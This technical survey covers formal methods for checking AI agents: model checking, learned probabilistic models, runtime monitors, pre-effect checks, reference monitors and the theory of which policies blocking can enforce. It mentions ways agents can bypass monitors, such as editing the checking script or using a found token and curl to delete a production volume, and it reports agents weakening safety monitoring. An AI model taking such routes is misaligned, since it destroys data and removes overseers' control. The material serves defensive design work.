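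Simple arithmetic gives the diameter of this model, but the diameter of most systems is hard to compute. Confirming that it is at most *i* requires showing that for every path of *i* + 1 steps there exists a path of at most *i* steps to the same state. A satisfiability solver looks for values that satisfy a formula, and a question that combines "for every" with "there exists" is much harder.

The solver can more easily find the longest path that never repeats a state. The length of this path is always a safe bound, because a shortest path never visits a state twice, but it may be much larger than necessary. In the repaired model, the agent could pay 1 a thousand times without repeating a balance, so this method gives 1,000 when 4 is enough. Sometimes even the true diameter is too large to check, as with the *n*-bit counter, which needs 2ⁿ − 1 steps to get from zero to its last state.

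Induction can avoid the problem. The solver looks for any state, not just one reached from the initial state, that satisfies the rule and has a successor that breaks it. If there is no such state and the initial states satisfy the rule, the rule holds forever. In the repaired model, a payment can't exceed the balance, so a balance of at least 0 stays at least 0 after a payment, and one step proves rule A. If other parties can debit the account, the proof fails at this step, because a debit of 500 from a balance of 100 leaves −400.

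Induction can fail even when the system is correct. Suppose the application enforces rule B with a lock that closes whenever the flag goes up and opens whenever it comes down. The solver may consider a state in which the flag is up and the lock is open, find that the system could send a message from there, and report a breach, although the system can never enter that state. Someone then has to add the missing fact, that the lock is closed whenever the flag is up, and prove it together with rule B. People typically have to find such facts by hand.

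### Where the model comes from

A hardware designer can derive the model from the circuit. There is no comparable description of what a language model will do next.

One solution is to leave the language model out of the formal model and let the agent make any tool call at any time, as the purchasing model does. A proof then holds whatever the language model writes, provided that the formal model describes the tools and their surroundings correctly. Dantas and colleagues describe such a system, AgentVerify, which places the language model inside a finite-state machine as a component that may choose any permitted option. The drawback is that some counterexamples will show behavior the agent would never produce.

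Many agents also run inside a program that fixes the order of some steps. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) automatically extracts this order from four common agent frameworks as a graph. The nodes are steps, such as a call to the language model, a tool or a human approval, and the edges are the permitted moves between them. To test whether a sensitive tool always requires approval, *Agentproof* removes the approval nodes and searches from the start. If the search still reaches the tool, some path skips approval. For rules about order, it combines the graph with an automaton that represents the rule, then searches the pairs of graph nodes and automaton states.

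The search takes less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. In 18 test workflows, the program found structural defects such as dead ends in 27% and a missing human approval in 55%. The researchers wrote these workflows themselves, so the figures don't show how common such faults are elsewhere. The graph also leaves out what the language model writes. A node for "run a shell command" looks the same whether the command lists some files or, as at PocketOS, deletes a production volume. If a workflow adds steps while running, the earlier result may no longer apply.

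A language model can also write the formal model from a description in ordinary language, but it may get it wrong. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which GPT-4o translated planning problems into a formal language. Its output was syntactically valid in 96.1% of cases but matched the intended problem in only 24.8%, and the best specially trained model reached 34.2%. Current language models may well do better. But a model checker can't detect whether the formal model describes the right system, so it may report "no violation" for a plan that is unsafe in reality.

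*MANTRA* (2026) uses bounded model checking to look for such mistakes. It generates a model of the agent's environment and a set of checks on the agent's behaviour, such as "check the inventory before assigning a warehouse picker". An SMT solver then searches for a trace, up to a fixed length, that satisfies all the checks but violates the model, or the reverse. Such a trace exposes a disagreement between the model and the checks, but the solver will not find an error that both contain.

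### Learning the model from traces

Another source is the agent's own record. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) builds a Markov decision process, a model in which the agent chooses an action in each state and each possible outcome has some probability. If the agent runs a test suite, for example, the tests may pass, fail or time out. AgentGuard records each step as the agent works, updates the probabilities from the observed frequencies, and passes the model to Storm, a probabilistic model checker. Storm computes quantities such as the probability that the agent will eventually succeed.

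Suppose that, out of 100 recorded attempts to fix a bug, 60 succeeded, 10 failed, and 30 sent the agent back to gather information before another attempt. If *p* is the probability of eventual failure, then *p* = 0.1 + 0.3*p*, which gives *p* = 1/7, or about 14%. Now suppose the agent can also use a second repair tool, which succeeds in 50 attempts out of 100, fails in 20, and sends the agent back in 30. Using only this tool, the agent would fail with probability 2/7, or about 29%. The model leaves the choice of tool open, so the model checker reports a minimum failure probability of 14% and a maximum of 29%.

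Koohestani applied AgentGuard to RepairAgent, an existing agent that fixes software bugs. The model's states were RepairAgent's stages of work, such as understanding the bug, collecting information and trying a fix, and the model's actions were RepairAgent's tools. This proof of concept showed that the parts work together but did not compare the computed probabilities with RepairAgent's actual success rate. The developer also had to define the states by hand, and rechecking the whole model after each update could become slow for a complex agent.

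*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice of states. It saves selected variables at each tool call, such as the number of files written. It then builds a decision tree of yes-or-no tests on these variables, such as "has the agent written any files?", choosing the tests that best predict which tool the agent will use next. Each leaf of the tree becomes a state. The probability of moving from state *s* to state *s′* with action *a* is the number of times this happened divided by the number of times the agent took *a* in *s*.

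From this model, Storm computes the maximum probability of success and the minimum probability of failure. Both assume that the agent always chooses the best tool. A high minimum probability of failure is a good reason to intervene, because no choice would avoid the risk. A low minimum offers little reassurance, because the agent may choose badly, so the maximum probability of failure would be more cautious for a safety check. In the example above, the minimum is 14%, so a limit of 20% would raise no alarm, although the second tool fails 29% of the time.

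The researchers tried TriCEGAR on a simple agent that reads and writes files. They generated 1,000 ordinary traces that mixed operations at random and 1,000 with deliberate anomalies, such as extreme lengths or unusual ratios of reads to writes. The program flagged traces that were improbable under the learned model. It detected both kinds of anomaly but also raised many false alarms about the ratios, apparently because some of its states lumped together different patterns of behaviour. The researchers plan to split such states when the model checker finds a counterexample that no recorded trace supports, but the prototype doesn't do this yet. The experiment tested how well the program detects unusual traces, but didn't test whether the failure probabilities are accurate.

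Rare events are the biggest weakness of a learned model. TriCEGAR treats any unobserved transition as impossible. If 1,000 runs contain no failure, the model's estimated probability of failure is zero, although an agent that fails in 0.3% of runs would show no failures in 1,000 runs about one time in twenty. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes compact finite-state machines learned from positive examples only. These have the same limitation, because a missing transition may be either impossible for the agent or simply unrecorded.

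*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents a program called TraceToChain that softens this by adding one to every count. With 100 visits to a state and eight possible next states, a transition that never occurred gets a probability of 1/108, or 0.9%. That number comes from the method, not from the agent, and adding one doesn't help with a tool or state that never appears in the traces. A model learned from the coding agent's routine work in staging would probably have left out the deletion of a production volume.

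A learned model can also leave out history that a rule depends on. In a Markov model, the next step depends only on the present state and action, so if the learned states don't include the flag from rule B, the model groups harmless messages with leaks. TraceToChain checks whether a chain based on the last two steps fits the traces better than one based only on the present state. On 15 artificial sets of traces with two-step memory, this test rejected the simpler chain every time, while a test based only on the time to success never did. The two-step test could still miss a dependence on something that happened twenty steps earlier.

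On held-out traces from seven artificial agents, TraceToChain's predictions of the share of runs that would succeed by a given step were off by at most 5.3 percentage points. Those traces came from known chains, so the result shows that the method can recover a chain when there is one. It does not show whether real agents behave like such chains, and tests on real runs from SWE-bench and τ-bench are left for later work.

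More data reduces the sampling error, which *ProbGuard* (2025) bounds with a stated confidence. But the bound applies only to the agent that produced the traces. If the language model, prompt or tools change, the old frequencies may no longer describe the agent's behavior.

### Monitoring the model's assumptions

Even when the agent is an ordinary program that a model checker can examine directly, someone still has to model its environment. *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) uses the same description of the environment first as the model for model checking and then as the specification for a run-time monitor. The monitor reports any behaviour of the real environment that the model excludes.

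They tested this on a cruise-control program, written as explicit rules rather than with a language model. The program receives four true-or-false inputs: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the driver is accelerating, whether the driver is braking, and whether the car has reached the speed limit. With no assumptions, any of the 16 combinations can occur at any time. They then assumed that the driver accelerates only when it is safe, and that the car reaches the speed limit only after the driver has accelerated.

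| Environment model | States | Time to check |
|---|---:|---:|
| No assumptions | 7,378 | 12 min 7 s |
| With both assumptions | 2,947 | 4 min 33 s |

The property checked was, roughly, that the car never stays in unsafe conditions forever without braking. It held in both models, so the assumptions only saved time here.

In a second version of the program, the driver could override the automatic braking. The property now held only under the assumptions, which exclude a driver who keeps accelerating in unsafe conditions and so prevents the car from ever braking. In the simulator, such a driver could cause a crash. The monitor reported an error at the moment of the unsafe acceleration, which showed that the proof did not cover that run. The monitor took about 0.5 milliseconds per event, regardless of the trace's length.

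The monitor detected the broken assumption but did not itself stop the car. The researchers suggest pairing it with a failsafe system or a person, or using it during testing to correct the model.

The proof of rule A for the repaired purchasing model depends on a similar assumption, that nobody else debits the account. A monitor could watch the bank's records for other debits and suspend the agent's payments when one appears. This would help if the debit left the account in credit, because the application could read the new balance before the agent paid again. If the debit itself overdrew the account, the monitor would detect it too late, and no check on the agent's actions could have prevented the overdraft.

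## How does a check before the effect differ from runtime verification and model checking?

A pre-effect check tests a pair, the present state *s* and the proposed action *a*. In the notation of Fernandez, Adm(*s*, *a*) is true if the constraints permit *a* in *s*. For the purchasing agent, this means:

- Adm(*s*, pay *x*) is true if *x* is no more than the balance in *s*.
- Adm(*s*, send) is true if the flag is down in *s*.
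- Adm(*s*, *a*) is always true when *a* is reading a file, filing a receipt or waiting.

Rule C is missing because the event that breaks it is a tick of the clock, which no check can refuse.

The check's verdict is separate from the predicate. Fernandez calls a check consistent if it allows only admissible actions and refuses only inadmissible ones. A consistent check may escalate either kind when it can't tell whether the action is admissible. A check that escalated every call would be consistent but useless, since a person would have to make every decision.

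### From proposal to effect

Suppose the agent has read a confidential contract, nobody has approved anything since, and the agent now tries to email a supplier.

1. The model writes a tool call with the supplier's address and the text of the message.
2. The program that contains the check holds the call, so nothing reaches the mail server.
3. The check reads the flag from a record that the agent cannot change.
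4. The flag is up, so the verdict is "refuse", or "escalate" if someone is available to approve.
5. After a refusal, the program drops the call and tells the agent. Had the verdict been "allow", it would have forwarded the call and the message would have gone out.

Holding the call makes prevention possible. Ferrando points out that even an event labelled "before" may only report an operation that is already under way. The record in step 3 must also come from a source other than the model. In Ferrando's tests, a claim of approval in a call's arguments did not count as an approval. The agent must also be told when a call is refused, because otherwise, as *Kairos* (2026) notes, it would continue as if the effect had occurred.

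*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) applies this cycle to cloud infrastructure. The language model writes an "intent" consisting of an action, a target, parameters and a justification, and never sends commands to the cloud provider itself. For example, an intent might be to terminate Node-A7x because it has run out of memory. Node-A7x is a placeholder, because a filter removes account numbers, network addresses and other identifying details from everything the model reads. Only the control plane, the trusted program that carries out changes, can match the placeholder to a real machine.

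The control plane runs two tests on each intent. The first applies written policies, such as limits on destroying production systems, to the true state. The second compares the justification with current measurements, so an intent to terminate a machine for high processor use fails if the load is only 15%. If both tests pass, the control plane creates short-lived credentials for that one action and carries it out. It then adds the intent, the verdict and a fingerprint of the state to a log in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one. If any part of this process breaks down, the control plane refuses the intent.

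He and Yu tested a prototype on 10,000 intents for simulated cloud operations, 2,500 of them unsafe. The policies blocked 2,325 of the unsafe intents (93%), the comparison with measurements blocked the other 175, and all 7,500 legitimate intents went through. The median delay was 12.4 milliseconds, of which the policy engine took 6.8. This perfect score is little evidence of how the prototype would perform with real agents, because He and Yu assembled the test set themselves. They counted an intent as unsafe if it was dangerous or contradicted its context, which are nearly the same criteria the two checks apply. A harmful intent that broke no written policy would pass if its justification matched the measurements.

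He and Yu also prove that every action the system executes has passed the evaluation. The proof assumes that nothing can change the infrastructure except through the control plane, which must therefore hold every credential that permits changes. That assumption would have failed at PocketOS, where the agent found a token that would have let it bypass any control plane.

### The same email under three methods

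All three methods need a statement of the rule. They differ in what else they need and in what happens when they are wrong.

| | Runtime verification | Model checking | Pre-effect check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | a trace | a model of the system | the present state and one proposed action |
| Covers | one run | every execution of the model, or every one up to a bound | one transition |
| Answers | during or after the run | usually before deployment | after the proposal and before the effect |
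| Needs to know | the events that the rule mentions | how the system and its surroundings behave | the facts that the rule depends on and what the action would change |
| If it misses a violation | nobody hears of the breach | the developer trusts a faulty design | the effect occurs |
| If it raises a false alarm | someone investigates a harmless run | someone repairs a fault that cannot occur | legitimate work stops |

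Suppose an agent reads a contract and then tries to email it to a supplier without approval. Before deployment, a model checker can give the developer the counterexample "read, send", which shows that the agent could leak a file but doesn't block the email. A runtime monitor reports the violation only after the supplier has the contract. A pre-effect check refuses the send, then lets the email go out if a person approves it and the agent tries again.

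The last two rows of the table explain much of the disagreement over how strict a check should be. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) argues for checking first because later checks can miss a failure that produces no error message. A software test passes if it doesn't cover the part of a file that the agent corrupted, and no person can audit every action of a fast agent. But a check can also wrongly block a harmless action. The paper's own guard tests whether a shell command parses and whether the program it names has the options the agent used. When a command doesn't fit this simple test, as some valid ones don't, the guard gives no verdict and lets it through. This avoids a false block but sometimes allows a bad command.

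### Is it a separate method?

Published definitions differ on whether a pre-effect check is a separate method or just online monitoring done earlier. *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (Ahrendt, Artho and colleagues, 2019), a report by a European research network, lists "runtime enforcement" among the names people use for the field of runtime verification. Dantas and colleagues define runtime verification of agents as checking each action before the system executes it. Leucker and Schallhart, however, define runtime verification as only detecting violations.

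A check before the effect is a form of enforcement, as Cassar (2018) uses the term in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*. A monitor for verification only reports. A monitor for adaptation may let a violation happen and then change the system to limit the damage or prevent a repeat. A monitor for enforcement anticipates the violation and counters it, usually as a proxy between the system and its surroundings.

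There is a good mathematical case for calling the check monitoring. Suppose the three-state monitor for rule B is updated after every completed event. When the agent proposes a send, the check looks up the state that the monitor would enter next. From "restricted", a send leads to "violated", so the check refuses it. Ferrando writes the general test as *ux* ∈ *L*, where *u* is the sequence of effects so far, *x* is the pending effect and *L* is the set of permitted sequences. This is the monitor's word problem with *x* appended to the sequence. Adm takes a state where a monitor takes a trace, but this makes no difference because the flag in the state stores exactly what the monitor would keep from the trace. *Agents as Software* (2026) accordingly classifies checks before a tool call as dynamic analysis, the study of programs as they run.

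The idea also dates back to at least 1972, when Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* described a "reference monitor" that validates every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) places a check on every tool call that an agent makes and calls this check a reference monitor. It does not claim that the principles or their application to agents are new.

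Those who consider a check before the effect a separate method can point to two things it needs that a trace checker doesn't. The first is a prediction of the action's result. The trace contains the new balance after a payment, but a check before the payment has to calculate it. If the account holds 200 and the agent proposes to pay 200, the predicted balance is 0 and rule A holds, unless the bank also charges a fee. In *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a separate service calculates the state that would follow each proposed action, and the system checks the proposal against that result. Rule B needs no such calculation, because the send is itself the violation.

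The other is control over whether the effect occurs. Ferrando proves that the completed effects always stay within *L* under four conditions:

1. Every effect passes through a point where the check can hold it.
2. Decisions and effects happen one at a time, so the check works from the true history.
3. The check rejects every *x* for which *ux* is not in *L*.
4. A rejected effect does not occur, and neither does one for which the check fails to return an answer.

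The proof is by induction. The empty sequence is in *L*. A rejected effect leaves the sequence unchanged, and a released one extends it to *ux*, which is in *L* by the third condition. Only that condition concerns a trace checker's verdict. The other three concern how the monitor is connected to the system, and without them even a monitor whose verdicts are always correct prevents no violations.

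He and Yu make the distinction differently. They write that runtime verification typically assumes a known model of the system, whereas their control plane sets a decision point before any change. They are right about the decision point, but their claim about runtime verification is doubtful, because Leucker and Schallhart list its ability to work on black boxes as an advantage. Whether the test is called "runtime verification" or "enforcement" is therefore only a matter of naming, while the substantive difference is whether the system can hold the action. A product described as "runtime monitoring" could have that ability or lack it.

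### Between a monitor and a model checker

A pre-effect check is also a very small case of bounded model checking. The search starts from the present state instead of the initial one, it covers a single step, and the action is already fixed. For a rule P about single states, the formula shrinks to

T(*s*, *a*, *s′*) ∧ ¬P(*s′*)

If some next state *s′* satisfies it, the action could break the rule.

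The two older methods can therefore be combined, and researchers had done so before anyone needed to check language-model agents. Leucker (2012), in *Sliding between model checking and runtime verification*, proposed a monitor that, like *Predictive Varanus*, ignores continuations that a model of the system rules out. Ahrendt and colleagues explain that before the first event, every run of the model is a possible continuation, so a monitor with an exact model would have to solve the whole model-checking problem before the system had done anything. A coarser model that permits more behaviour than the real system takes less computation to search, but leaves more verdicts inconclusive. A developer can place the monitor anywhere between the two methods by choosing how detailed the model is.

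A model checker normally returns to an earlier state and tries another path. On a live system, it can do this only inside a model. *From Model Checking to Runtime Verification and Back* (2018) describes how to run a model checker on a program that acts on the outside world, and restricts it to a single execution because those actions can't be undone or replayed. For the same reason, a pre-effect check has to predict the result of an action, such as sending an email, because it can't perform the action to find out.

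Another way to combine the methods is to divide the work between them. In *Model Check What You Can, Runtime Verify the Rest*, Hinrichs, Sistla and Zuck propose proving in advance that a property holds whenever an assumption is true, then monitoring the assumption in operation. In one of their examples, a web shop depends on a credit card company's server, whose code the shop's developer cannot inspect. The developer proves that the shop meets its deadlines if the server replies within 15 milliseconds, and a monitor times the replies.

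Hinrichs and colleagues also use the idea to save computing time. A detector for race conditions, which are errors that depend on the order in which parts of a program reach shared data, can slow a program tenfold or more. They proved that a simple locking protocol works as long as no more than two processes compete for the same resource, so the slow detector needs to run only when a third process competes for it. The cruise-control study likewise monitored the assumptions behind its proof.

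A pre-effect check extends this scheme because it can sometimes make α true. The proof of rule A for the repaired purchasing model assumes that no payment exceeds the balance, and a check can guarantee this by refusing payments that are too large. It can't guarantee that nobody else debits the account, which the proof also assumes.

*ProbGuard* draws on all three methods. It learns a Markov chain from past traces, uses the chain during a run to estimate the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state, and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold the user sets.

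### Anderson's three requirements

Anderson wrote for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. The threat was a malicious user with a legitimate account who could run any program on the machine. The reference monitor would compare each attempted access with a table that had a row for every user or program, a column for every file or device, and the permitted operations in the cells. Anderson set three requirements for the hardware and software that carry this out:

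- It must be tamper-proof, since anyone who can alter it can also switch off its protection.
- It must always run. If the system suspends it for some programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

A Honeywell computer of the time, the HIS 635 with the operating system GCOS III, failed all three. Its hardware checked that each user's program stayed within its own area of memory, but programs relied on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that check suspended. Even if the operating system itself were counted as the reference monitor, it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and testers had broken into it several times.

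For an agent, the entries in Anderson's table must depend on the current state. A fixed entry can record that the agent may pay, but not that it may pay 200 only while the balance is at least 200. With state included, the three requirements apply unchanged, though how strictly they apply depends on the threat. *Look Before You Leap* assumes an agent that makes mistakes but doesn't try to get around the check. It leaves agents that do to a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to everything else. But an agent can interfere with a check without being hostile. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

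### Where to put the check

The first two requirements depend largely on where the check runs.

| Place | When the check runs | Protection from the agent | Information available |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own program | on calls made through its tool interface | weak | the full call, the task and earlier calls |
| A gateway between agent and tools | on all calls, if no other route exists | good, if it runs separately | the full call and earlier calls through the gateway |
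| The tool's server | on all requests to that service, if every route includes the check | good, if the agent has no administrator access | the service's true state, but little about the agent's other actions |
| The operating system | on the files and connections of local programs | good, if the agent has no administrator access | files and addresses, often without their meaning |

A check inside the agent's own program runs every time only if every programmer routes calls through it. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) presents SoundGate, which sits at the one point where an agent framework calls its tools. A second program scans the code for direct calls that skip SoundGate, but it can miss calls constructed at runtime and calls inside third-party libraries, so it only makes accidental bypass less likely. Tampering is also easier when the check runs inside the agent's program. Ferrando warns that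 AgenticRV does not isolate malicious Python code running in the same process, and an agent that can edit files may be able to edit the script that checks it.

A gateway puts the check in a separate process. The gateway in *Causality Laundering* (2026) is the only connection between the model's application and a server that provides tools through the Model Context Protocol. Each call goes through four layers of rules, and any layer's refusal is final. The agent cannot change the rules. But the claim that every call passes through the gateway holds only for the deployment the paper describes. If the agent also has a shell and a working credential, it can contact a service directly, as the PocketOS agent did with `curl`.

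*Stop Means Stop* blocks that route with a rule in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel lets the tools' processes connect to the gate and refuses every other network address, so network traffic has to go through the gate even if someone forgets to send it there. The rule covers only network connections, so it doesn't stop a tool from deleting local files without going through the gate.

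*AgentBouncer* (2026) can detect such a deletion because it intercepts system calls, the requests by which a program asks the operating system to open a file, delete it or connect to the network. It can therefore block one harmful action inside a tool while the rest of the tool's work continues, which a check on the tool call alone cannot do. *Kairos* also works on the host machine. It refuses or releases outgoing effects and records where incoming data came from. Schneider proved in 2000 that a monitor that can only stop a run can enforce only safety properties. *Kairos* avoids this limit by holding an effect and releasing it later.

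Checks at the lower levels have limited information about what an action means. A check on system calls can detect that a program is connecting to a mail provider, but if the connection is encrypted, the check may not be able to distinguish an email to a supplier from a new calendar entry. The tool's server can interpret each request, and it receives requests from every source, including shell commands that bypass a gateway. Even a check on the server can miss a route, though. Railway's 48-hour delay, for example, did not cover deletions sent through its API.

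Anderson's third requirement, smallness, depends more on the check's design than on where it runs. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* keeps language models out of the decision and computes each verdict from a single string of text. *AgentBouncer* sends requests outside a prepared list to a language model, which judges whether they are safe and necessary for the task. The model can handle unforeseen cases, but nobody can analyse it completely, so this part of *AgentBouncer* does not meet the requirement. The model's mistakes can also spread, because the system reuses each verdict for the rest of the run and the model can extend a permission for one file to everything in its parent folder.

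*Agenra* (2026) comes closest to what Anderson asked for. Its core is a small program in Lean, a language in which developers can prove properties of their code. Before a tool runs, the core checks the call and deducts any quota or approval it uses. For approvals, it checks only that one exists and that the agent hasn't already used it. The proofs don't cover the Python code that passes calls to the core, the behaviour of the tools, or the judgement of the people who approve actions.

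The best place for the check also depends on the rule. The bank's server is the best place to check rule A because only it has a record of every debit. Checking rule B requires information about both the agent's read of a confidential file and the send. Neither the bank nor the mail server has a record of the read, so the check belongs in the agent's program or a gateway, with a kernel rule to block other ways of sending data out.

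## Which constraints can be enforced by blocking actions?

A check that can only allow or refuse actions cannot enforce every rule, however accurate its verdicts are. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) explains this limit for any mechanism that observes each step a program is about to take and stops the program if the step would break a policy. Firewalls and Anderson's reference monitor both work this way. By definition, such a mechanism has no information about what the program will do later or could have done instead.

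Schneider defines a policy as a condition on the whole set of executions a program can produce. Three facts about the mechanism limit which policies it can enforce.

1. It observes a single execution, so its verdict can depend on nothing else. The policy must therefore come down to a condition P that each execution meets or fails on its own.
2. It cannot use the future. The program might halt at any moment, so the mechanism cannot let a bad execution continue in the hope that a later step will put it right. If a finite execution τ fails P, every continuation of τ must fail P too.
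3. It has to act at some definite step. If an execution fails P, even an endless one, then some finite beginning of it must already fail P.

Together, these conditions define a safety property. If a policy is not a safety property, no mechanism of this kind can enforce it.

Rule B, under which the purchasing agent sends nothing outside after reading a confidential file until a person approves, meets all three conditions. The rule that a receipt must eventually follow every payment doesn't meet all three, because an execution that ends right after a payment breaks the rule, but the same execution followed by a receipt satisfies it. A mechanism that can't base its decisions on future actions would have to stop the agent at the payment, and so would forbid all payments. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves the same for checks on tool-using agents, using the rule that a confirmation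 must follow every payment. A check that doesn't interfere with well-behaved agents has to allow the payment, and the confirmation may then never come.

### The security automaton

Schneider also showed how to build the mechanism as a *security automaton*, a machine that accepts exactly the executions a safety property permits. The automaton for "no send after a file read" has two states.

| State | read a file | send | any other step |
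|---|---|---|---|
| no file read | move to "file read" | stay | stay |
| file read | stay | no transition | stay |

The automaton runs alongside the program. Before each step, the mechanism looks for a matching transition. If there is one, the program takes the step and the automaton moves to the new state. If there is none, the mechanism stops the program. The monitor for rule B had a third state, "violated", which a blocking automaton doesn't need because the mechanism stops the program before a violation occurs.

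A check on an agent usually refuses one call and lets the agent try something else, which is less harsh than stopping the whole program. Schneider found that adding this option would not change which policies are enforceable. Replacing a forbidden call with a permitted one can save useful work, but Ray similarly concludes that it does not make any more rules enforceable.

A security automaton may have infinitely many states, so it can track the data that some rules depend on. Rule A needs the exact balance, and a daily limit on transfers to each recipient needs a separate total for every recipient. Applying such a rule to one call is easy, but analysing it in advance can be much harder. Ray proves that when rules can use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero, no algorithm can determine for every rule whether it would ever block anything. An algorithm can determine this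 for the class of rules whose counters only go up and are each compared with a fixed number. This class still includes spending limits, quotas and a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws access.

How well the automaton works also depends on how it defines each step. Schneider warned that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and the definition of "send" has to include them all. *Tether* (2026) shows the same difficulty in agents, using a policy that forbids uploading a file if the agent copied it from a listed server and has not rewritten it since. The policy can express this rule directly when the agent has separate tools for copying and writing files. When the agent has only a general shell tool, each event is a string of commands, and the policy can only approximate the rule.

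### Information flow and availability

Two common security goals fall outside Schneider's boundary. The first is to keep information about a secret from reaching an outsider. Suppose the purchasing agent reads a confidential contract and then orders 40 chairs. Nothing in this execution shows whether the number came from the contract. That depends on how many chairs the agent would have ordered if the contract had been different, which is a fact about other executions.

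Blocking actions can even leak information. If the agent might order any number of chairs whatever the contract says, someone who sees the order learns nothing about the contract. But if a check blocks every order that doesn't match the contract, that person can tell from the order how many chairs the contract specifies.

Mechanisms described as preventing information flow therefore enforce a stricter rule instead. Rule B, a partial example, blocks every message after a confidential read, even one containing only a notice that a delivery will be late. To prevent all leaks, it would also have to cover payments, since their amounts could carry information.

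The other goal is availability. The policy that nobody is denied a resource *forever* is not a safety property, because the system could still grant access at the next step, however long someone has waited. Adding a maximum waiting time makes the policy a safety property, because nothing later can undo a wait that exceeded the maximum.

Even so, a blocking mechanism cannot enforce the version with a time limit. It can stop the program, but time keeps passing, and the person is still waiting when the limit is reached. If the limit counted the program's own steps instead of seconds, the mechanism could enforce it by stopping the program before it used its last permitted step. Schneider concluded that a constraint must be a safety property to be enforceable, but that not all safety properties are enforceable.

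### Actions that a check can only observe

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) turned this exception into a general theory. It divides actions into *controllable* ones, which the mechanism can prevent, and *only observable* ones, which it can't. A clock tick is only observable, and so is an administrator's decision to change someone's permissions if the mechanism sits in a different part of the system.

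They also require a mechanism to be *sound*, meaning that it prevents every execution that breaks the policy, and *transparent*, meaning that it never stops an execution that complies. Soundness alone is easy to achieve for any policy that permits doing nothing, because a mechanism can block everything, but the transparency requirement rules out such a mechanism.

Basin and colleagues illustrate the theory with two policies that look much alike:

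- After a failed login, nobody may log in for at least 3 ticks.
- A delivery must follow every request within 3 ticks, unless the system stops first.

Both are safety properties, but only the login policy is enforceable. The mechanism can't prevent the failure or the ticks, but it can record the failure, count the ticks and refuse every login until enough of them have passed. This is sufficient because only a login can break the policy, and logins are controllable.

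After a request and three ticks, the system still complies with the delivery policy, because a delivery could arrive before the next tick. If the fourth tick comes first, that tick breaks the policy, and the mechanism has no chance to intervene. Stopping the system at the third tick would not help, because the fourth tick would still come.

In general, Basin and colleagues prove that a policy is enforceable exactly when it meets three conditions:

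- Every trace that breaks the policy has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair and that does not end in an only observable action.
- A program can decide, for any finite trace, whether some continuation still complies.
- The empty trace complies, so the system is not in violation before it has done anything.

The first condition strengthens the definition of a safety property. A violation must become irreparable at an action that the mechanism could have refused.

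This also explains how checks fare on the purchasing agent's rules.

| Rule | Action that breaks it | Can blocking guarantee it? |
|---|---|---|
| A: the balance never falls below zero | a payment, or a debit by another party | only if nobody else debits the account |
| B: no unapproved send after a confidential read | a send | yes |
| C: a receipt within 3 ticks of each payment | a tick | no |

Rule C has the same form as the delivery policy. Once the agent has paid, a check can refuse every further payment and message, but the original payment still reaches age 4 at the fourth tick. Blocking can guarantee rule C only by refusing all payments, which is sound but not transparent.

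A check can enforce weaker rules with a similar purpose. It could refuse new payments while an earlier receipt is overdue, which would keep an agent from accumulating many missing receipts. Or the deadline could count the agent's own actions, as in Schneider's example. If the rule allowed at most two other actions between a payment and its receipt, the check could let two pass and then refuse everything except filing the receipt. The agent might still do nothing and never file the receipt.

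### Testing whether a policy is enforceable

If a deterministic finite automaton describes a policy, a program can determine whether the policy is enforceable before developers deploy a check for it. The program looks for a reachable state in which the system still complies but an action that the check can only observe, not block, would break the policy. The delivery policy is unenforceable because its automaton has such a state after the third tick.

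Basin and colleagues prove that deciding whether a policy is enforceable is PSPACE-complete for finite automata in general, which describe the *regular* languages. A program can solve the problem with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the automaton, but it may take exponential time, and the problem is as hard as any other solvable with that much memory. The same holds for policies written in linear temporal logic. Adding time limits to the formulas makes the problem EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required may grow exponentially. When a policy is enforceable, the construction also produces a mechanism that enforces it.

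For *context-free* languages, the problem is undecidable. These languages can describe nested structures of any depth, which a finite automaton can't. For example, a policy might require the system to undo all its previous actions in reverse order after a failure before it continues. Enforcing this policy requires a stack that records every action so far.

Even so, this particular policy is easy to classify by hand. It is enforceable if the mechanism can prevent failures. If the mechanism can only observe them, a second failure may occur partway through the undoing and break the policy, and the mechanism cannot stop it.

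### Enforcing a rule by adding actions

Rule C would be easy to enforce if the mechanism could file the receipt itself. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies a mechanism that can do such things, the *edit automaton*. It can *suppress* an action, preventing its effect while the program continues, and *insert* an action that the program did not request.

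With both powers, an edit automaton can hold back a series of actions while the program carries on as if they had taken effect, then release them if the series turns out to be valid. Databases handle transactions similarly. The automaton can therefore enforce a rule that an execution breaks temporarily, such as one requiring every transaction to be complete, because the outside world receives only complete transactions.

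Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce every *renewal property*, provided that the empty execution is valid and a program can decide whether any finite execution is valid. Under a renewal property, an infinite execution is valid exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are valid. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some other properties, such as the rule that a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit.

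The rule that a receipt must eventually follow every payment is not always a renewal property. Suppose the agent makes payments 1 and 2, files receipt 1, makes payment 3, files receipt 2, makes payment 4, and so on forever. Every payment eventually gets its receipt, but after the first payment at least one receipt is always missing. An automaton that held back the payments until every receipt was filed would hold them back forever. Ligatti and colleagues give the same example with resources that a program opens and closes.

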